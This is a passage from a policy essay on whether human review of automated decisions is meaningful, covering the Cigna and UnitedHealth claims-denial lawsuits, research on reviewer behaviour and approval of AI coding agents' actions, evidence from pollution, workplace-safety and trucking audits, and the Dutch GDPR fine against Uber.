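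The paper record of such a denial can look normal. Cigna admits that it used PxDx on claims from Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas, two of the plaintiffs. By Cigna's dates, it wrote to them 32 to 45 days after the services. Someone who had only the letter and the bill might assume that a doctor had considered the claim during those weeks. The average of 1.2 seconds shows otherwise, but it would appear only in the timing data.

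The California case has narrowed since it began in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge's March 2025 order dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits. According to Cigna's reply, the order also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the case. A claim for other remedies under ERISA, the federal law on workplace benefits, survived, as did a claim under California's unfair competition law.

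By August 2026 the case had two named plaintiffs, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. That month both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposing deadlines of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to certify a class and 11 January 2027 for Cigna's response. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the lawyers in the two cases are sharing witnesses.

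### UnitedHealth's length-of-stay predictions

The dispute at UnitedHealth concerns a subtler influence on doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages members' care after they leave hospital, often in a skilled nursing facility. A tool called nH Predict estimates how long each patient will stay there, based on what happened to similar patients. Patients and their families allege in a lawsuit filed in November 2023 that the company used these predictions in place of doctors' judgement to cut off cover.

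UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a different process. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, follows the patient's stay and may approve further cover but not deny it. A coordinator who can't tell whether the care is still necessary refers the case to a doctor, whom naviHealth calls a medical director. Only a medical director can deny cover, after an individual review under Medicare's criteria and without relying on nH Predict.

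UnitedHealth admits that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs the facility. The coordinator makes the final decision on those dates, and Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway. Even so, the timing of reviews can affect the outcome without any doctor seeing the prediction. If each review carried a 5% risk of wrongly ending a patient's cover, a patient reviewed four times during a stay would face a risk of about 19%. A tool that led coordinators to schedule more reviews, or earlier ones, would therefore increase wrongful denials even if doctors made every denial conscientiously.

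Whether the doctors had time to be conscientious depends on how many cases the coordinators referred to them, which UnitedHealth has not given in this account. The company reports about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, or roughly 16 coordinators for each doctor. If each coordinator referred two cases a day, a doctor would have about 15 minutes for each case, including the time needed to read the facility's notes. At five referrals a day, that would fall to less than six minutes.

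The records that patients receive contain little detail. When cover is about to end, the facility gives the patient a standard notice whose content the federal Medicare agency regulates. The patient gets a detailed explanation only after appealing. The files also include nH Predict's reports, but finding a report there doesn't prove that a doctor relied on it, and the prediction could have influenced a case even if the file has no report.

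The outcomes changed after 2019. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a Senate investigation, published in October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth adopted both at the same time, so the increase could have come from the predictions, from stricter doctors at naviHealth or from a change of policy. We can't tell which from the denial rate alone.

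A judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth promises in its plan documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. The company therefore wrote the human-involvement requirement at issue itself, and the requirement doesn't contain the word "meaningful". If the evidence shows that doctors signed every denial after a brief glance, the court may have to decide whether they "made" those decisions.

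In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much of the evidence that would help answer this. The company must produce documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, and papers from its AI Review Board. It must also produce evaluation, pay and discipline records for coordinators and for the medical directors who make recommendations on this care. Those records could show whether anyone was penalised for departing from the predictions.

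Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. On damages, the plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), filed in August, that members overpaid for plans that promised one kind of claims review and delivered another. UnitedHealth wants to reply that courts can't revisit rates filed with a regulator. If the plaintiffs' theory succeeds, members could recover money without proving that any particular denial was wrong.

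### Green's case against oversight rules

The two insurers defend themselves by pointing to the doctor who signs. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that laws requiring human oversight encourage this kind of defence. He collected 41 documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance and material on two controversial kinds of American risk assessment.

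| What the policy does | Documents |
|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 |
| Stresses that a person keeps discretion over the decision | 14 |
| Demands "meaningful" human input | 7 |

Restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to avoid because, read literally, they don't apply once a person nominally signs off. Regulators and courts have partly addressed this, as when a Dutch court refused to accept token human involvement at a ride-hailing platform. Green has a more basic objection to the other 21 documents, which is that discretion doesn't help if people use it badly, and he finds that they usually do. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they tend to be harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same score.

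None of the seven documents that demand meaningful input defines it precisely. Together they suggest that the reviewer should be able to overrule the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green argues that each condition either fails to improve decisions or is very hard to meet. He also criticises guidance that treats near-constant agreement with the system as a sign of full automation. He argues that officials who trust an algorithm so little that they want people to overrule it regularly should improve it or stop using it.

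He concludes from this that oversight rules can do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court relied on judges' discretion to correct the tool's errors, and it upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it raises the concerns the court meant to settle.

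Green also thinks that these rules move blame down the hierarchy. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a face recognition match, the technology companies blamed the officers who had used the system. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The officers probably were careless, but they had not chosen to buy the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

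Something similar may be happening in the UnitedHealth case. Because the surviving claims depend on who made the decisions, the court declined to order disclosure of the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind nH Predict. The plaintiffs may therefore learn much more about whether doctors relied on the predictions than about whether the predictions were good.

Green's evidence is strongest on accuracy, which is only one of the reasons for involving a person. Abolishing the oversight rules would also leave flawed systems with even fewer restrictions. Green accepts this, and proposes that agencies publicly justify an algorithm before adopting it. His argument seems most persuasive against governments and firms that cite human review as a reason not to examine the system itself.

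### When reviewers put the employer first

A reviewer can pay attention and still fail to protect the people affected. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with the help of AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a generic system that discriminated, and others from a system programmed to be fair.

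Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Those with the fair system made less gender-biased choices, although their own biases still affected the results. The design of the system therefore did more to reduce discrimination than the presence of a reviewer. An auditor who compared the two groups' override rates would not have detected that one group was approving discriminatory advice.

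In interviews after the experiment, participants said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. Employees generally do what they think their employer wants, which limits what a human-involvement requirement can achieve. A recruiter who believes that the firm wants a certain kind of candidate may review every application carefully and still approve a system that unfairly favours that kind. The firm would have paid for real review, and the log would show plausible review times.

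### Approving the actions of AI agents

People who use AI agents regularly review machine decisions, even though no regulator requires it. These agents carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and running code, and many request permission before they edit a file or run a command. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported that users approved 93% of these requests.

A high approval rate may mean only that most of the requests were sensible, but it makes each approval weak evidence of careful review. If a user approved 93% of requests at random and the agent proposed one disastrous command, the user would have a 7% chance of stopping it. Mitchell and colleagues call it "approval fatigue" when users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also describe experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume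 that code is correct if it passes its tests.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more encouraging picture of experienced users. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for hundreds of sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have stopped approving each step and instead stepped in when something looked wrong. Some of those interruptions were probably changes of mind rather than corrections, so the figures don't measure how many harmful actions the users stopped.

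This evidence is useful for judging firms because these users have little reason to fake a review. They are usually reviewing work done for themselves or their team, and they may have to repair any damage. If approval becomes a reflex even for them, it will become one for claims reviewers and recruiters too, including at firms that want real review.

### Where reviewers do help

Reviewers have caught errors in some settings. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. An evaluation found that staff overrode many of its errors, as Green acknowledges. They were probably well placed to notice mistakes, since they handled the reports themselves and could know things about a family that the algorithm's score didn't reflect.

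*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the survey that Wilson and colleagues cite, found that human–AI teams generally did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to do better than either alone, however, when the person was more accurate than the AI. A recruiter who knows the job well may therefore improve the results of a crude screening tool but worsen those of a very accurate one.

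Green cites experiments in which people who made a preliminary decision before seeing an algorithm's suggestion used its advice better. Colorado's August draft rules would have encouraged employers to follow this order, though it takes more work than approving a finished recommendation.

In the insurers' case, these findings suggest that a doctor adds most when the doctor has information that the software lacks. A medical director who reads the nursing notes or calls the facility might learn that a patient lives alone and can't climb stairs. A doctor looking at a list of mismatched codes is unlikely to learn anything.

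### Deliberate nominal review and honest inattention

A firm's logs may look the same whether it planned nominal review or its reviewers became complacent. The cost model covers only firms that plan nominal review. An employer that pays for ten minutes of review per application, and believes it gets ten minutes of judgement, is more likely to respond to evidence that its reviewers miss most errors than to a larger fine.

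Managers control some causes of nominal review. They decide how many reviewers to hire, how long each case should take and what happens to staff who disagree with the system, and a larger expected fine gives them a reason to change those decisions. Other causes, such as automation bias and loss of skill, aren't deliberate, and reviewers can't overcome them simply by wanting to avoid a penalty.

Some evidence points fairly clearly to intent. Software that lets a doctor submit 50 denials without opening a file, or a staffing plan that allows seconds per case, is a product of design, not of an individual's lapse of attention. Emails in which reviewers complain about a target and managers keep it would be stronger evidence, because they would show that the managers knew about the problem.

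Where such evidence is missing, an auditor could give the same reviewers two different sets of seeded test cases, the first at their normal pace and the second with double the time. If they catch many more errors with the extra time, the cause is their workload, which managers can fix. If they catch no more, the likelier causes are automation bias, lack of skill or a poorly designed screen. The result would show whether hiring more reviewers would help, though it wouldn't prove what the managers intended.

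A law that punished only deliberate nominal review would give managers a reason not to find out whether their reviewers were exercising judgement. A firm that never tested its reviewers could always claim it believed they were, while a firm that tested them and found a problem would have created evidence against itself. Regulators can avoid rewarding ignorance by treating a failure to check as a breach in its own right and reducing the penalty for firms that look for the problem and correct it.

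## Evidence on whether audits change conduct

Making firms check their reviewers helps applicants and patients only if the checking changes what the reviewers do. No published controlled study seems to have tested this. Such a study would audit the reviewers at randomly chosen firms, leave other firms alone, and compare how many planted errors each group caught. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI systems in public services, compared several configurations of one model on one task. It didn't observe what human reviewers decided, and it recommends testing that next.

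Economists have tested audits and inspections more rigorously in pollution control, workplace safety and trucking than for human-involvement requirements. Outsiders can measure water pollution, injuries and crashes much more easily than they can measure human judgement.

### When the audited firm hires the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to file a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private audit firm. The firm visits in three seasons, samples the air and wastewater, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules included sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and could audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

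*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that nobody involved trusted the audit results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one would have cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Some auditors presumably never took all the pollution samples. Comparing an audit's price with the cost of the work would also work for audits of human review. Re-deciding 100 job applications at ten minutes each takes nearly 17 hours, or €600 at a reviewer's wage of €36 an hour, so an auditor who charges €400 for the whole audit probably hasn't re-decided them all.

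Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under a reformed system, which made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Technicians from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings at the same spots in the plant. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced and typically came about ten days after the audit.
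4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the technicians' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the technicians also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare both groups of auditors' results with an independent measurement.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
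|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Technicians' dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, while the technicians found that 59% did. The auditors seem to have written down figures low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. The reform removed most of the false reports, though the 39% in the table suggests that some auditors kept inventing figures. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the change.

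About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Among plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, one standard deviation of biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, was 203 milligrams per litre. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30.

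Yet the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about three percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The cuts in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under half the limit. Honest reports gave a plant a reason to clean up only if it expected the regulator to act on them.

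A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the estimated effect, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine, including the plants' long records of violations. A more important limit for human review is that around 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit, and the dirtiest plants under the old system seem to have been especially likely not to file. Reforming the auditors did not get more plants to file, and it would not reach the New York employers that have decided their hiring tools are exempt.

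The researchers had too few plants to test the four changes separately, so they tested them as a package. Some of their results still offer clues about individual changes. Auditors at the reformed plants had been reporting steadily lower pollution, but their figures jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when accuracy began to affect their pay. More tentatively, audit firms that had recently had a client re-checked under the old system began reporting more accurately for their other clients under that system.

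The parts of the reform also depend on one another. If auditors were randomly assigned but their work was not re-checked, a plant could still bribe its auditor. With re-checks alone, auditors known for leniency would still win the most business. An auditor who was paid more but not monitored could take the money without doing better audits. A regulator that copied only the cheapest part should therefore not expect the same result.

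### Choosing which firms to inspect

Gujarat's regulator also sends its own inspectors to factories. In an experiment alongside the audit reform, the same team doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that these plants improved compliance only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits than on the visits the regulator chose.

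The regulator had been concentrating on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might get ten inspections a year while half of all plants got fewer than one. The researchers estimate, from a model fitted to the experiment, that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about plants.

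This weakens the case for auditing firms by lottery, which looked strong in the inspection game because every firm caught paid the full fine. In Gujarat, inspectors on random visits often found plants whose violations were too small for the regulator to punish severely. A lottery for auditing human review would probably have the same weakness if the regulator fined only the worst offenders.

Random inspections did better in California, where the workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, picked workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% relative to the comparison group. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95%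 confidence intervals of 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or put firms out of business.

The Cal/OSHA study was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names and had to build a matched comparison group. The US Department of Labor's review of the study therefore rated the causal evidence "moderate". A later study of OSHA, the federal safety regulator, supports the result. OSHA also allocated some inspections at random, and Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. They also estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors to the workplaces where inspections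 would prevent the most. Random selection made the effect measurable in both American studies, but neither shows that random selection is the best way to choose firms.

Audits can probably improve workplace safety more easily than they can improve human review. An inspector can see that a saw has no guard, and once the employer fits one, it tends to stay there. The employer also benefits. Levine (2012) estimated in testimony to Congress that one inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000, assuming the effect lasted five years. Health insurers get no such savings from careful review, which tends to mean paying more claims.

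Some causes of nominal review are visible and fixable, though, like a missing guard. An inspector can see a button that lets a doctor deny 50 claims at once and order the insurer to remove it. A doctor's habit of agreeing with the software without opening the file is harder to see, and it can return after the inspector leaves.

Levine's team measured injuries with workers' compensation claims because inspections don't change employers' incentives to record those. Inspectors often tell employers to keep fuller injury logs, so logged injuries can seem to rise after an inspection. Very large manufacturing plants reported more than twice as many injuries in the late 1980s after OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few of them for poor record-keeping. Anyone who tests audits of human review will need a similar source that the firm doesn't write. For health insurance, this might be the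 rulings of outside bodies that hear patients' appeals. Review times and override rates from the firm's own logs are unsuitable because an audit gives the firm a reason to change how it keeps those logs.

Regulators of automated decisions would struggle to target their audits as Gujarat's regulators did, because complaints are rare and firms can fake the review times in their logs. A regulator could at least test whether the logs are a useful guide. With 240 audits a year, for example, it could use 180 on firms with suspicious logs and 60 on firms chosen at random. If it found nominal review just as often among the randomly chosen firms, the logs weren't helping it choose which firms to audit.

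### Accurate logs and no fewer crashes

American law limits how long truck drivers may work because tired drivers cause accidents. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. Since 18 December 2017, the US Department of Transportation has required nearly all heavy trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which is much harder to manipulate. The department had predicted the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

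*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested this prediction using millions of roadside inspections and crash records from before and after the mandate. It compared small carriers, most of which had to install the devices, with large carriers that had installed them years earlier. According to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, carriers with a single truck committed 43% fewer violations of the working-hours rules after the mandate, but 26% more unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes among small carriers did not fall relative to crashes among large ones, and may have risen.

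The researchers' explanation is that most of these drivers earn more when they cover more miles, and a driver with fewer hours can earn the same by driving faster. Criminologists call this offence displacement, meaning that people who can no longer get away with one offence commit another. The same team's earlier analysis in MHL News, *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, showed that enforcement strengthened the mandate's effect on hours violations. Inspectors found deliberate hours violations in 10.6% of their checks on independent drivers before the mandate, 8.0% in the first months after it and 6.0% once the government raised the penalties in April 2018.

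The crash result is somewhat uncertain because the data end in September 2018, less than nine months after the mandate began, and freight volumes were changing at the time. The researchers adjusted for shipping volumes and the number of small carriers. They have fairly good evidence that crashes didn't fall, but weaker evidence that crashes rose.

In Gujarat, plants' records were false, and the worst plants cut their pollution once auditors began reporting accurately. Under the trucking mandate, drivers' records became mostly accurate, but the roads got no safer because drivers' pay hadn't changed and working hours were a poor measure of danger. Fatal truck crashes are linked more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue.

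A log of review times measures human involvement only indirectly, much as a truck's logging device measures safety. Suppose a regulator requires an insurer's doctors to keep each file open for five minutes, and software records the time accurately. A doctor who has to clear 120 files in an eight-hour day would need ten hours, so the doctor opens two files at a time and reads neither properly. An auditor could catch the overlap, but the doctor could then find another shortcut that the log doesn't record. To prevent this, the regulator would also have to examine the workload of 120 files a day.

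### Audit as ritual

Some scholars doubt that audits are mainly a way of finding things out. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors tend to check an organisation's own control systems more than its work, so organisations learn to produce whatever is easy to audit and the public is reassured without much scrutiny. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that when civil rights laws didn't clearly define discrimination, employers responded by setting up equal opportunity offices, policies and grievance procedures. Judges increasingly accepted these as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked.

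The same could happen to "meaningful" human involvement. If most firms adopt a written policy, a training course and a sign-off screen, and regulators then call that package good practice, a firm could satisfy the rule by reviewing decisions in name only, without hiding anything. Spain's list of oversight documents is a plausible starting point for such a package.

Gujarat's old audit system was close to what Power describes, with safeguards on paper and a regulator that reviewed the reports mostly as a formality. But the experiment there also counts against the most pessimistic reading of Power, because changing who hired and checked the auditors was enough to make the audits informative. Trucking is a harder case for defenders of audits, because the monitoring worked as intended and drivers still took risks in other ways.

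*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when a firm's promise to police itself leads to better compliance, using data on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace enforcement backed by penalties.

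Facilities were not assigned at random, so some of this could be selection, since those that volunteered without a threat were probably keener to comply in the first place. Even so, the finding about past records bears directly on the AI Act, under which vendors of hiring software assess themselves whatever their history. A regulator could reasonably rely on a firm's internal tests of its reviewers if the firm has a clean record and expects outside inspections. But the regulator would be unwise to accept the same tests as the remedy at an insurer it had just caught approving denials in batches.

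### Measuring a judgement twice

Gujarat's re-checks worked because a technician could return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant. Pollution varies from day to day, but the variation averages out over many readings, so a persistent gap between the auditors' and technicians' figures reveals misreporting by the auditors. By contrast, an auditor who opens a job application ten days later can judge whether the applicant deserved an interview, but can't observe whether the recruiter thought about the application.

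An auditor could instead have a second person decide a random sample of cases without seeing the first decision. In the earlier example, a careful reviewer left 20 wrong decisions per thousand and a rubber-stamper left 40. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would require re-deciding about 500 cases, which takes more than 80 hours at ten minutes a case. That calculation assumes the second person is always right. Two good recruiters probably disagree about far more than 2% of applicants, so in hiring their disagreements would hide the difference between a careful reviewer and a rubber-stamper. The method is better suited to decisions with a clearer answer, such as whether a health plan covers a particular scan for a particular diagnosis.

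Economic theory offers a better substitute for repeating a measurement. Duflo and colleagues mention a proposal by the economist David Rahman for monitoring someone whose job is to observe. The employer secretly changes what the person is supposed to observe, then checks whether they report the change. The researchers didn't need to tamper with the factories in Gujarat, because pollution varies by itself and a technician can re-measure it. Auditors of human review can't repeat the measurement, so they have to change what the reviewer sees, as a seeded test case does.

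Seeded cases can't prove that a reviewer ignored a particular real applicant's file. A rejected applicant who wants to know what happened in their own case needs that proof, but an audit doesn't, because it judges the firm's process.

An auditor with access to the live queue could also question reviewers shortly after they decide. For example, the auditor could ask a recruiter who approved a rejection three minutes ago what the applicant's last job was and why it didn't fit. A recruiter who had read the file could usually answer, while one who had only clicked would have to guess. Like the surprise visits in Gujarat, this would work best if reviewers didn't know when to expect it. The questioning would be awkward, though, and recruiters could prepare by skimming each file for one memorable detail. Nobody seems to have tested this method for this purpose.

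### Assigning, paying and re-checking auditors

In most audit regimes, the audited firm hires the auditor. New York City employers do so under Local Law 144, and under the AI Act a provider that needs a notified body can generally choose which one. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every third-party audit market they knew of.

Changing this for audits of human review would not have to cost much. If a regulator covers 2,000 large firms and wants 240 audits a year at €20,000 each, an annual levy of €2,400 per firm would pay for all of them. By comparison, the hypothetical firm in the cost model saves €590,000 a year through nominal review. The regulator would keep a list of qualified auditors, decide who audits whom and pay the auditors a fixed fee from the levy. Gujarat's reform also looks worthwhile. The researchers estimated that it cost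 about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, although they call these figures far from definitive.

Duflo and colleagues add that assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor needs time to learn the client's business. That is probably true of auditing claims reviewers, which requires understanding the insurer's software, coverage rules and staffing. A three-year assignment would spread that effort over several years, at some risk that the auditor and the firm become friendly.

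Re-checks would address that risk if the regulator aimed them at the auditor as well as the firm. A second auditor could plant a separate set of errors at one in five audited firms, a few weeks after the first audit. If the first auditor reports that a firm's reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted errors and the second finds they caught 12 of 50, either the firm coached its staff for the first audit or the first auditor was lenient. The regulator could hold back part of the fee until it knew which. The second auditor needs watching too, because Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period.

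No study here isolates the effect of surprise, but the Gujarat audits suggest why surprise matters. Plants knew the date of each ordinary audit in advance, so they could run their pollution controls properly for that day. Only the re-checks were unannounced. Similarly, a firm with a fixed audit week could halve its reviewers' caseload until the auditor left, which is a reason to spread seeded cases over the whole year.

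## Fines, liability and how violations come to light

In August 2026 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 because its software had cut drivers off from their work without a person making the decision. The case began with a complaint rather than an audit, and the fine is the second-largest in the GDPR's history. Uber has appealed, so the courts may still reduce or annul the fine.

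### What Uber's software did

Uber's software tracked drivers' behavior and customer ratings. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters) that the software looked for signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare or trips that a driver accepted without meaning to complete. Suspected fraud or low ratings led to suspension and, according to the Dutch regulator (AP), persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, attributes the AP's finding to the "complete absence of human intervention".

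The AP found that Uber had breached Article 22 of the GDPR. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little to comply with Article 13, which requires a firm to tell people about automated decisions when it collects their data.

Accounts differ on when the Uber incidents happened. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, which summarizes the AP's decision, puts them between 2018 and 2022. *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026), which reports the AP's announcement, gives the same years. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) starts the period in 2020, perhaps because the drivers complained that year. The 2018 start date is much better supported.

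Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never left a permanent deactivation to software, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Whether it left permanent deactivations to software is a factual question that its records should help settle. The temporary suspensions also raise a legal question, because Article 22 covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and a driver who loses an afternoon's fares has a weaker case than one who loses a month's.

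If Uber's figure of 126 is right, automating those decisions saved it only about €4,500 for the year, assuming an hour's review of each driver at the €36 wage in the cost model. Fraud suspensions were presumably far more common, and automating them also let Uber act sooner, because a dishonest driver can keep overcharging customers until a reviewer opens the file.

Ravia and Hammer put Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 at about €44.5 billion. The GDPR caps the fine for this kind of breach at 4% of turnover, or about €1.78 billion. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the €825 million fine at about 1.85% of turnover, or 46% of the maximum.

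### How the drivers reached the regulator

The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, which filed a collective complaint with the CNIL in 2020 and added to it in 2021. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, helped drivers seek data about the algorithmic decisions that affected their work. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the AP led the investigation under the GDPR's one-stop-shop procedure. The complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in December 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in July 2024, for sending their data outside the EU. Uber is contesting both.

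Uber's drivers were better placed than rejected job applicants to discover automated decisions. A driver whose account stops working notices at once and knows what it costs. Drivers could also find others with the same problem through unions and rights groups. And Uber had disclosed some of the automation. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of a related case, notes that Uber's privacy notice listed the deactivation of fraudulent users as an example of automated decision-making. A rejected applicant usually gets the same email whether a person or a program made the decision, and has no way to find the other 3,599 people who were rejected.

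Many people also don't know they have grounds to complain. PPC Land cites AP research in which nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention in automated decisions.

Complaints are therefore best at exposing omission, and only when the decision hurts people who can find one another. Other violations came to light through former employees, who told reporters about Cigna's batch denials, and students, who found that most New York employers had posted no audit. People inside the firm are probably the best witnesses to nominal review, because those who click "approve" know how little they read.

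### What delay does to deterrence

About six years passed between the complaint and the fine. Uber says it ended the fraud suspensions in 2021 and deactivations for low ratings in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), so the fine can't have caused it to stop. The complaint and the drivers' lawsuits may have, though the company may have had other reasons.

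A fine deters a firm less when the firm expects to pay it years later. If the hypothetical firm from the cost model discounts future money at 8% a year, a €5 million fine paid in six years is equivalent to paying about €3.15 million today. The detection probability needed to make real human review worthwhile then rises from 11.8% to 18.7%.

A single fine for several years of conduct deters even less. A firm that rubber-stamps decisions for four years saves €2.36 million. Even without discounting, one €5 million fine at the end deters the firm only if it thinks its chance of ever paying is above 47%. The GDPR tells authorities to consider how long a breach lasted, so they can correct for this by fining longer breaches more.

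Basing the fine on turnover also helps offset the effect of delay. The AP used Uber's turnover for 2025, although the conduct had ended by 2022. If a company's turnover grows by more than 8% a year, its maximum fine grows faster than discounting reduces it. A company with falling turnover still gains from delay, and one that goes bankrupt may never pay the fine.

Firms also have reason to doubt that courts will uphold an announced fine. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under legal challenge. A Rome tribunal annulled a €15 million fine against OpenAI in 2026, and a Luxembourg court sent Amazon's €746 million fine back to the regulator. A firm that expected the courts to halve an €825 million fine, and expected to pay the rest in six years, would value it at about €260 million today. That is still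 far more than most firms could save by cutting reviewers.

Dutch fines are rare but large. European statistics cited by PPC Land show fines in 0.03% of Dutch cases between 2018 and 2023. This resembles the low probability and high fine that Becker recommended for offenders who are indifferent to risk. But firms must estimate that probability from very few examples, and they would lose the most prominent one if a court annulled the Uber fine.

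### When the firm says a person decided

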